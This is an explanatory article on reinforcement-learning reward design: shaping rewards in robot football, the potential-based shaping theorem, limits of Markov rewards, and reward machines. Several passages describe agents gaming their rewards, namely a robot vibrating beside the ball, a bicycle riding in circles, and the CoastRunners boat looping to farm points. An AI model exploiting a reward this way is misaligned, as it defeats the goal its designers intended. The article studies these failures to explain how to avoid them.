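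A group of developers tried both rewards with five-a-side teams. Using checkpoints, they easily trained a team that beat the simulator's built-in opponent, but the team they trained on goals alone couldn't even beat players who moved at random.

The researchers then changed the practice matches but still rewarded the team only for goals. In the first exercise, four attackers started next to the goal with only one defender nearby, so even clumsy players sometimes scored. Later exercises added defenders, moved the players further from the goal and placed the ball at random. Each lasted at most 40 seconds. After about two billion steps of training, the team won full five-minute matches by around 13 goals against both the easy and the hard version of the built-in opponent.

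The goal-only reward was enough once the team had chances to score, but the developers had to supply a lot of football knowledge through the exercises. They also had to correct the exercises. Fixed starting positions produced a team that could play only from those positions, and one exercise with a loose ball was too hard until they added easier versions.

### DeepMind's humanoid footballers

A physical robot has to learn how to stand and walk before tactics matter. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid 51 cm tall to play one-against-one football on a pitch of 5 by 4 metres. *Science Robotics* published the study in 2024. The policy trained in a simulator and then controlled real robots, setting target angles for 20 joints 40 times a second. The final reward had these terms:

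| What the code measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | +1000 |
| Conceding a goal | −1000 |
| Forward speed | +0.1 |
| Speed towards the ball | +0.05 |
| Moving towards an opponent less than 1 m away | −1 |
| Lying on the ground, leaving the pitch or entering the penalty area | −0.5 |
| Staying upright | +0.02 |
| Torque (twisting force) at the knees | −0.01 |

The reward for a goal is much larger than the other terms, but it applies only once, while most of the others apply 40 times a second. The discount factor of 0.99 also quickly reduces the value of future goals. By the listed weights, a goal ten seconds away is worth about 18 and one 20 seconds away about 0.3, while walking forwards indefinitely at half a metre per second is worth about 5. For a robot that is still far from scoring, the small reward for walking therefore counts for more than the goal.

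The researchers tested having the robot learn everything at once, with rewards only for goals scored and conceded. It learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. This met the coded goal, and the policy got stuck there. A first clumsy attempt to stand up and walk would probably have led to fewer goals than rolling, so the policy could not improve through small changes.

With the extra rewards and a penalty for lying on the ground, the robot learned to get up and then stood still. It never learned to walk or score, even though the reward included terms for forward speed and speed towards the ball. Standing still was probably safer because of how the terms were weighted. A robot on the ground loses 0.5 points per step, or 20 points a second, while walking straight to the ball at half a metre per second earns about 3 points a second from the two speed terms. One second on the ground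 therefore cancels nearly seven seconds of walking, and a robot still learning to walk will fall often.

Haarnoja and colleagues overcame this problem by splitting the training into two stages. In the first, they trained two policies. One learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately and stayed down. Training episodes for this policy ended whenever the robot it controlled fell, so it did not have to learn to get up. The other policy learned only to get up, with a reward for matching a series of poses from the robot's existing hand-written routine.

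In the second stage, they trained a single policy to do both. Training encouraged it to imitate the football skill when the robot was upright and the getting-up skill when it was not. Once the policy's expected return passed a set threshold, training stopped encouraging imitation, and the policy could improve on the skills it had copied. It also played against earlier copies of itself, which taught it to defend. The robot received no positive rewards while it was on the ground, even if it scored a goal by rolling.

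The researchers added two of the terms in the table for a different reason, to fix problems on the real robots. Fast running and hard kicks put so much stress on the robots' knees that gears broke, and the torque penalty was meant to reduce that stress. The policy had also learned to lean forwards, which made it faster in the simulator but often made the real robot fall on its face. The upright term gives full reward only if the robot leans less than about 11.5 degrees. With both terms, the robots rarely broke a knee gear and still played well. They walked 181% faster than with the robot's scripted controller and took 63% less time to get up. In a test where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts on the real pitch and 35 of 50 in the simulator.

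### Robot football in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still divides the problem into parts, but it now often uses recordings of people to replace some of the rewards engineers used to write. Much of this work trains separate skills, such as kicking and dribbling, rather than whole matches.

*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (November 2025) made practice more productive by changing how the simulator resets. When the ball goes into the goal or off the pitch, the simulator moves only the ball, so the robot learns to kick repeatedly from whatever position it has ended up in.

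A kick is hard to learn from because, as *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) notes, the useful contact lasts less than ten milliseconds and the robot finds out only later where the ball went. The paper describes a common recipe in which engineers adapt a recording of a human kick to the robot's body and reward the robot for following it. Following the recording teaches coordination that task rewards alone "struggle to discover". The recipe also includes rewards for the ball and the target. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) starts with imitation and introduces a few task rewards afterwards, to reduce conflicts between the rewards.

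Football has such conflicts, since a good kick speeds the ball up and trapping slows it down. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (November 2026), the code turns on each skill's reward only while that skill is in use, but keeps the terms for posture, smooth movement and joint limits on throughout. The dribbling reward, for instance, is highest when the ball moves at the speed and in the direction that the robot has been told to take it. *SkillX* (2026) also trains one policy for dribbling, trapping and shooting, but gives each skill its own model of natural movement and its own critic, a network that estimates future reward.

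*HierKick* (2026) uses a controller trained in advance for walking. A "coach" policy adjusts the robot's speed five times a second, and rewards for different stages guide it through approaching the ball, lining up, dribbling and shooting. This two-level system earned more reward in training than a version that learned everything together. The result suggests that the two-level system learns more easily, but a higher training reward does not necessarily mean more goals.

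### Necessary rules or cheaper training

The win-only Dota run, the goal-only football team and AlphaZero, which never had intermediate rewards, all suggest that such rewards mainly save computation. But each had other help. AlphaZero could search ahead using the exact rules, every finished Dota game had a winner, and the football developers chose starting positions from which a beginner could score.

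The Dota run is also weaker evidence than it looks. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254, almost 100 points more than the win-only policy, after much more training on far more computers. Nobody knows whether a policy trained only on wins would have reached that score. Training OpenAI Five took ten months even with the full list of rewards, so if training on wins alone had required ten times as many games, the same machines would have needed more than eight years.

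The humanoid results are better evidence that some extra rewards are necessary. When Haarnoja and colleagues removed the forward-speed term, the agent did not learn the football skill at all. This shows only that it failed within the training they gave it, which for the full version was about two billion steps, or 580 days of simulated play. Random movement might eventually have produced a walk. But if the time required grows exponentially, an engineer with a limited budget has no practical reason to treat the skill as learnable without the extra reward.

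Even a useful hint can make the final result worse. Removing the reward for moving towards the ball slowed learning of the football skill at first, but the skill ended up slightly better. In the full one-against-one game, removing the same reward made the final policy slightly worse. It seems nobody could have known this without training with and without the reward in each case.

More computation would not remove the need for the knee-torque and upright terms, because they were not added to speed up learning. The simulator's knees do not break, so longer training on goals alone would not teach a policy to spare them, and might well produce even more damaging ways to run. Engineers could instead simulate worn gears and end the match when one fails, and the win signal would then account for the damage. The penalty for running at an opponent has the same purpose as the injury penalty in the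 football example.

Rewards that speed up learning are risky because a policy can get better at earning them without getting better at winning. Berner and colleagues ran into this problem by accident. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. The researchers think training had not found this improvement because the total shaped reward was about the same for both versions. They had based their rewards loosely on a method that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof did not cover their version.

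Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, saw the same problem more often in a small strategy game. Their shaped reward gave 10 points for a win, 1 for each resource harvested and 4 for each combat unit produced, so three combat units earned more than a win. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point usually ended with similar totals of this reward, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. The researchers therefore trained on the shaped reward and chose which policies to keep by their wins and losses.

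## Can engineers reward intermediate steps without changing the goal?

Engineers can reward intermediate steps without changing which policy is best if they write the extra rewards in a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) and traced some well-known failures to extra rewards of other forms.

### The ball-toucher and the circling bicycle

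Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) retell one such failure. Designers wanted a football robot to score goals and also rewarded it for touching the ball. The robot stayed beside the ball and vibrated, touching it repeatedly, and never tried to score.

Suppose a goal earns 10 points and a touch earns 1. A robot that touches the ball 100 times and never shoots earns 100 points, while one that touches it once and scores earns 11. If play continues after a goal, the robot could do both, but scoring would raise its total only if it could have made fewer than ten touches in the time lost.

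Raising the reward for a goal helps only up to a point. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per touch, touching the ball at every step forever is worth 100. If the robot has to stop touching the ball to score, scoring is the better choice only when the reward for a goal is more than about 122 for a goal 20 steps away, or more than about 2,000 for one 300 steps away.

The other famous case is a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of each circle brought the bicycle closer to the goal and earned a reward, and the rest cost nothing. (The Brown slides blame a reward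 for balancing, but the researchers' own account blames the reward for progress.)

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a bicycle on a short row of positions, with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the engineer adds 3 points for every move to the right, a move right earns 2 and a move left loses 1. A trip right and back therefore earns 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat it for ever.

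### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues' solution is to charge for moving away exactly what the program earned for moving closer. The engineer gives every state s (the complete situation at one step) a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the bicycle is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem holds for any choice of Φ: every policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it, and the other way round.

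The proof only requires adding up the bonuses. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The return discounts each bonus according to when it arrives:

| Move | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁ to s₂ | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂ to s₃ | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The γΦ(s₁) in the first row cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. Whatever the path, the total is

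γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. If the episode ends, the engineer removes the term by setting the final state's potential to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state. The bonuses therefore change every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

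If the football robot has a potential of 1 when it is touching the ball and 0 when it is not, with γ = 0.99, it gains 0.99 for reaching the ball, loses 0.01 for each step it stays there, and loses 1 for leaving. If it touches the ball and steps back, it gains 0.99 and then loses 1 a step later, which discounting reduces to 0.99. This loop adds nothing to its return, however many times the robot repeats it. If the robot stays on the ball for ever, the discounted small losses also add up to exactly 0.99, so it can raise its return only by scoring.

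In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 make a move right worth 2 and a move left worth −4. A round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

With discounting, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s earns a total bonus of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is slightly above zero if the potential is negative. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) puts this gain at no more than about 0.06 for a six-step loop in its experiments. But the loop also delays everything that follows, so later bonuses are discounted by a further γᴸ. The bonuses from s onwards total −Φ(s) without the loop and (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) − γᴸΦ(s) with it, which is also −Φ(s). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that single steps round a loop may earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

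### What other bonuses can do

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can change the best policy in some environment. Suppose two routes of the same length lead from A to B, and the bonuses add up to 3 on one and 1 on the other. Bonuses based on undiscounted potentials would add up to the same amount on both routes, because the sum would depend only on A and B. If the route with the smaller bonus earns 1 more in ordinary reward, it is the better route, but its total including the bonus is 1 lower, so training favours the wrong route.

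Bahrpeyma stresses that the converse only rules out a guarantee that other forms of bonus are harmless in every environment, so an engineer who knows enough about one environment may be able to show that a particular bonus is harmless there.

Giving a bonus only once prevents loops, but it can still change the goal. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and a team earns a one-off 0.5 for carrying the ball into the penalty area. A long shot with a 30% chance of scoring is worth 0.3. Carrying the ball into the area and then scoring 20% of the time is worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so training will favour the attack that scores less often. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the same warning about reward code written by language models. According to the paper, bonuses at every step are even more dangerous, because an agent can earn more reward by delaying the end of an episode.

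### Endings and other players

The engineer has to set the final potential to zero because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One earns no ordinary reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped return is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore learns to choose the first ending whenever γ is above about 0.1, which it nearly always is in practice.

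If the potential is zero wherever an episode stops, the last bonus subtracts whatever potential the policy has built up. Without that bonus, the total would depend on the potential of the state just before the end. In football, for example, if the potential rises as the ball gets closer to the opponents' goal, a team could gain extra reward for having the ball there at the final whistle.

Grześ applies the rule to time limits too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the potential when a 324-step limit cuts off an episode. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential, so their guarantee is approximate.

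If several systems learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The theorem then covers Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no system can do better by changing only its own. Grześ reports that potential-based bonuses neither add nor remove equilibria, even if each system has a different potential. However, a bonus could still change which equilibrium the systems reach and lead them to a worse one.

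Here too, the potential must be reset to zero when the game ends. Grześ describes a two-step game in which the players can finish with +10, +9 or −10. The −10 ending is not an equilibrium because one player could avoid it by moving differently at the start. Without the reset, a large enough potential on that ending makes it an equilibrium.

### Good potentials and slow learning

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but training may not find it any sooner. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering exploration away from useful states.

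Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several simple algorithms that estimate the future return from each action, adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the initial estimate. A potential is therefore a first guess at how promising each state is, which the learner must correct if it is wrong.

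The ideal potential is V*(s), the return that the best possible policy would earn from state s. With it, the reward plus the bonus equals r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which averages zero for the best action and less for any worse one, so the learner would need to look only one step ahead. But an engineer who knew V* would already have nearly solved the task.

An approximation can be enough in a simple world. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, a program had to cross an empty grid where each attempted move had an 80% chance of going in the intended direction. They estimated the remaining time by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8. Potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time, but on an empty grid, the distance to the goal is already enough to identify a good move.

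Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a harder case in November 2026. Their program crosses a 9-by-9 grid with a line of lava that has a single gap, and sees only the 7-by-7 area around it. They compared training on the goal alone with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest safe path. They also tried a bonus that pays for progress in a straight line and charges nothing for retreat, much like the bicycle's. Each version had ten training runs:

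| Extra reward | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Payment for progress only | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The progress-only bonus also failed in all ten runs on an easier map that had a wall instead of lava. The program went round in loops in nearly every test episode. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to about 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever is worth about 2.0 after discounting, while reaching the goal is worth less than 1.

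The straight-line potential has the theorem's guarantee, but it didn't clearly help, probably because the straight line often leads into the lava. It also made early deaths more than twice as common, partly because the potential is reset to zero when an episode ends. The potentials are negative distances, so the reset gives the program a bonus for ending the episode, even by dying. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns about 0.5 and the best ordinary step about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same discounted total whether the program dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But the larger immediate reward can easily mislead a program that has barely started learning.

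The shortest-path potential did help, but the researchers computed it from a full map that the program could not see, so the bonuses in effect revealed the route. Even this potential was unreliable. On the map with the wall, when the program had a narrower view, it never learned in three of ten runs with the potential, although it learned in all ten runs without a bonus. The researchers suspected that a small bonus for standing still was responsible. They added a constant to the potential to turn this bonus into a penalty, but the program still failed in two of ten runs, and the cause remains unknown.

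### Why practice departs from the theorem

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover OpenAI Five's rewards. One reason is that a hero is rewarded for gaining gold and keeps that reward after spending or losing the gold. If the reward were based on a potential, it would be subtracted when the gold was gone. The reward for health is closer to the theorem's form because it falls when a hero is wounded and rises when the hero heals. But the rewards also shrink as the game goes on, so losing health after 5 minutes lowers the total reward about 1.7 times as much as regaining the same amount after 15 minutes raises it.

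For language-model agents that carry out long tasks on websites, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls exact potential-based shaping "rarely tractable" because nobody knows the true potentials. It gives up the guarantee to give the agent frequent feedback on progress. The guarantee holds for any function of the state, not just the true potential, but it is hard to find a function that helps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains a model to write computer-checked proofs, likewise uses the shaping theorem only as a guide to what good feedback on each step would look like.

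Potential-based rewards may save engineers some of the work of tuning weights. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared them with ordinary extra rewards on a humanoid robot. The potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but training was much less sensitive to their size.

Sometimes an engineer wants an extra reward to change the best policy. Haarnoja and colleagues penalised torque at the knees because the fastest way to play was breaking their robots. A potential-based penalty would have left that way of playing optimal. The theorem also preserves the coded goal when the engineer has left something out of it. If a football reward counts only wins, no potential-based reward will make the best policy give up any chance of winning to prevent injuries.

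### Attempts to extend the guarantee

A 2015 method was meant to make any bonus safe by converting it into a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. The amount the potential subtracts then differs between actions, so the program has to add it back before choosing one. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) showed that the method could still change the best policy, and proposed shrinking the bonuses to zero by the end of training instead.

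*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) keeps the bonuses but corrects them during training. The program estimates future task reward and future bonus separately. If an action looks worse for the task, the correction lowers its bonus enough to keep it worse overall. Bahrpeyma reports that this preserved the benefit of rewarding novelty in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, where earlier corrections did no better than training without the bonus. The guarantee that bonuses won't change the goal assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy, and the corrections depend on estimates that may be wrong before then.

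Another approach is to improve the potential as training goes on. The bonuses still cancel if the program calculates each one using the potential of s when it left s and the potential of s′ when it reached s′. Bahrpeyma warns that this can fail in programs that store old moves and learn from them again later. If the program updates only one of the two potentials for a stored move, the bonuses no longer cancel.

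*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to guide the potential, so engineers don't have to write one by hand. The potential improves throughout training. If the model wrongly estimates how close a state is to the goal, learning may take longer, but the best policy stays the same. If engineers used these estimates directly as rewards, the same errors could change the goal.

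## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Potential-based bonuses preserve whatever goal a reward function encodes, but they help only if an engineer can write the goal as a reward. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook, proposed that this is always possible. Under his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the system receives as it acts.

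John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right, and every goal can be written as a reward, then anyone who fully solved reinforcement learning would have succeeded at building AI, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities, including perception, language and social skill. They thought a single number could represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that reward may well produce some of these abilities, but that it needs more than one number. Animals pursue food, water, safety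 and company separately, even though evolution may select only for reproduction. For example, an animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days.

The biological argument shows how animals work, but it doesn't settle whether a single reward could train a machine to do as well. The mathematical results are more direct evidence.

### Turning the same way twice

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend only on the current step (the situation, the action and possibly the next situation) and ignore everything before it. These are called Markov rewards, and they are the standard kind in reinforcement learning. The researchers defined a task in three ways:

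- a set of acceptable policies, which must all score higher than the rest
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them uncompared
- a ranking of trajectories (sequences of situations and actions), such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or else get to a halfway point in under twenty"

For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One such task requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

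A smaller version shows why. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and can turn left or right at each. Either turn at the first junction leads to the second, and the robot should turn the same way both times. A Markov reward assigns the numbers a and b to left and right at the first junction, and c and d to left and right at the second.

| Turns | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | a + c | Yes |
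| Right, right | b + d | Yes |
| Left, right | a + d | No |
| Right, left | b + c | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two acceptable routes therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the engineer picks. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor. Memory would help, because if the robot's situation at the second junction included its first turn, the engineer could give a reward of 1 for matching that turn.

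Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setup, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different. But people don't choose their goals at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often engineers run into the problem.

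The same paper gives a fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It calculates how often each situation is visited under each acceptable policy and under policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, then solves for rewards that score the acceptable policies higher. This requires a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for a real football match. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

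### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues approached the question from the other side and asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (everything that happens, in order) and between gambles on histories. They proved that a matching Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is equally happy with both.
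- **Transitivity:** preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step.

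The first four come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth is new, and the junction task violates it. The robot should prefer the same direction as its first turn, so changing the first turn reverses the preference. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink a preference.

Goals that meet only the first four conditions can still be written as a reward, but that reward may depend on the entire history. The engineer would reward each step according to how much it changed the value of the history so far.

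*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* therefore neither confirms nor refutes Sutton's claim. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that an engineer who accepts the claim gives up any goal that involves values people cannot compare. For example, a coach may have no view on how many wins would make up for an injury, which is different from thinking that a win and an injury matter equally.

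### Risk, several objectives and ways back

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that Markov rewards cannot express most goals of three common kinds. In an earlier paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, they argued that not every goal can be written as a reward.

Their results depend on what it means for a reward to express a task. If a task is a single policy with a fixed action for each situation, some Markov reward always makes that policy the best one. The engineer could give a reward of 1 for every action that matches the policy, but would already need to know how to play. Skalse and Abate instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because training on a hard task rarely finds the best policy.

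By this standard, a single reward can replace several only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, a single reward cannot rank teams by whichever of two measures they do worse on, or give one measure absolute priority over another.

Caution about risk is also hard to express as a reward. Someone may prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference with a utility curve that flattens as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return for every possible trajectory, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical cases. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the system has already earned, which a Markov reward doesn't take into account.

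Silver and colleagues' claim about risk is true of some tasks but not in general. For example, KataGo's score reward follows a flattening curve, which is easy to apply because the final board shows the whole score.

The third kind of goal concerns what a system could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In a single known environment, an engineer could list every situation with no way back and penalise each one. But the list would be wrong in a different environment, and making it requires knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

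### Winning without fouling

Suppose an engineer wants a team to win without fouling, and writes a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for any other result and −0.1 for each foul. Ignoring the discount, a foul that raises the chance of winning from 60% to 75% adds 0.15 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.1, so the best policy is to commit it. The same is true of any foul that raises the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Late in a close match, pulling down an attacker who has only the goalkeeper to beat could easily do that, and human defenders sometimes foul for the same reason. If a loss scores −1, as in the eight-line reward, a foul that turns losses into wins only has to raise the chance of winning by more than five points.

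If a win is worth 1 and the penalty for a foul is above 1, no deliberate foul is worthwhile, because nothing can raise the chance of winning by more than 100 percentage points. But the team will still risk fouling by accident. With a penalty of 1.5, a tackle with a 2% risk of a foul lowers the expected reward by 0.03, so the team will still make the tackle if it raises the chance of winning by more than three percentage points. This doesn't meet the goal of winning "without fouling", though many coaches would be happy with it.

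Alternatively, the engineer can have the system maximise its chance of winning while committing no more than, say, one foul per match on average. The engineer then has to choose a limit on fouls, but doesn't have to decide how much a foul should count against a win.

A fixed penalty can't always reproduce a constraint. Suppose a team wins 40% of matches with no fouls if it plays cleanly, and 60% with two fouls per match if it plays rough. If the limit is an average of one foul per match, the best plan is to choose between the two styles by coin toss before each match, which gives 50% wins and an average of one foul. Now replace the limit with a reward of 1 per win and a penalty of λ per foul. Clean play is then worth 0.4 per match and rough play 0.6 − 2λ, so training favours rough play in every match if λ is below 0.1 and clean play in every match if λ is above 0.1. At 0.1, all mixtures of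 the two score 0.4, so the reward doesn't rule out constant rough play, which breaks the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes this point with a two-state example in which the best policy must also choose at random.

These preferences also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar case. The team prefers clean play to rough play because rough play breaks the limit. But if the team mixes each half and half with clean play, the mixture with rough play meets the limit and wins more often than clean play alone, so the preference reverses.

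Constraints can still be handled by adjusting the penalty during training, raising it while the team is over the limit and lowering it while the team is under. According to the blog post, the penalty should adapt faster than the policy. In the post's simulation, the policy swung between extremes when the penalty adapted more slowly.

A limit on the average also permits ten fouls in one match if the next nine matches have none. A limit of zero rules this out, but if every tackle risks a foul, only a team that never tackles can meet it.

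### "Pass the ball, then shoot, and never foul"

Some notations let an engineer directly state prohibitions and the order of events. Abel and Ho (2026) compare eleven ways of writing goals in *The syntax and semantics of goals* and list several, including constraints and temporal logic, that can express more than Markov rewards. They note that Markov rewards remain convenient because they suit dynamic programming, which efficiently calculates the value of each situation from the values of those that follow.

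Linear temporal logic was designed for specifying how systems should behave so that engineers could verify them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain its main operators: F means "eventually", G "always", X "at the next step" and U "until". With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the instruction becomes

F(pass ∧ X F shoot) ∧ G ¬foul

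This formula requires a pass at some point, a shot at some later step, and no foul at any step. It also allows a shot before the pass. To forbid that, an engineer can add (¬shoot U pass), which means no shot until there has been a pass. Training then maximises the probability that the whole formula is true, so nobody has to choose a penalty for a foul.

A reward machine does a similar job with a small diagram of stages. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot that earns 1 for fetching coffee and delivering it to an office, but gets nothing if it breaks a decoration on the way. The football version needs three stages:

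| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No pass yet | Pass | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Waiting for a shot | Shot | 3 | 0 |
| 3. Waiting for the final whistle | Final whistle | End | 1 |
| Any | Foul | End | 0 |

If nothing relevant happens, the machine stays in its current stage. If a foul and another event happen together, the foul takes priority. The policy receives the current stage as an extra input, which gives it the memory that a Markov reward lacks. A machine that records the first turn would solve the junction task in the same way. The learning program can also use the table, for example to practise each stage separately or generate shaping bonuses automatically.

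### What the notations cost

Both notations need code that detects passes, shots and fouls, so, like any other reward, they can be no more accurate than that code.

Reward machines also can't count without limit. Four stages are enough for a rule that allows three fouls and ends the match without a reward at the fourth foul. But "commit fewer fouls than the opponents" sets no maximum number of fouls, so it would need infinitely many stages.

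A temporal logic formula is either true or false, so once a team has broken a rule against fouls, it has no reason to avoid a second one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, where nothing happens by chance, temporal logic can only sort policies into two groups, while an ordinary Markov reward can rank three. In other cases, temporal logic and reward machines can express a ranking that Markov rewards cannot, so neither temporal logic nor Markov rewards can express everything the other can.

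Learning from a formula can also be impossible to guarantee. Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can promise a nearly optimal policy, with high probability and after a finite amount of experience, only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the formula is true. Formulas that require something to happen "eventually" or "always", with no time limit, do not meet this condition.

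Their explanation uses two environments that look the same at first. In both, a robot with two buttons must eventually reach a goal. In the first environment, each press of one button has a tiny probability p of taking the robot to the goal, and each press of the other has the same probability of taking it to a dead end. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. Pressing the correct button for ever is certain to succeed and pressing the wrong one is certain to fail, but until something happens, the robot can only guess which is which. If p is one in a million, 10,000 presses give it only about a 1% chance of finding out. However many presses the engineer allows, p can be so small that the robot probably won't find out.

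Discounted rewards avoid this because, when p is tiny, the agent usually reaches the goal so late that the reward for it is almost zero, and choosing the wrong button reduces the total only slightly. Engineers can also assume a minimum value for p or use a discounted version of the logic.

A football match also avoids the problem, because when it ends we know whether the team passed, shot and never fouled. The guarantee may still require an impractical number of matches. A household robot that must never break anything, with no end date, never reaches a point where we know it has succeeded, so no amount of practice fixed in advance can give that guarantee in every possible home.

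## How do coded rules come apart from the goal?

In the best-known failures of coded goals, an engineer could have written a suitable reward, but the code rewarded something slightly different, and that difference changed what the system learned.

### The boat that never finished its race

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course.

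OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play a boat-racing game with the game's score as its reward. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It steered in a large circle and timed each pass to hit the targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score was on average 20% higher than human players'.

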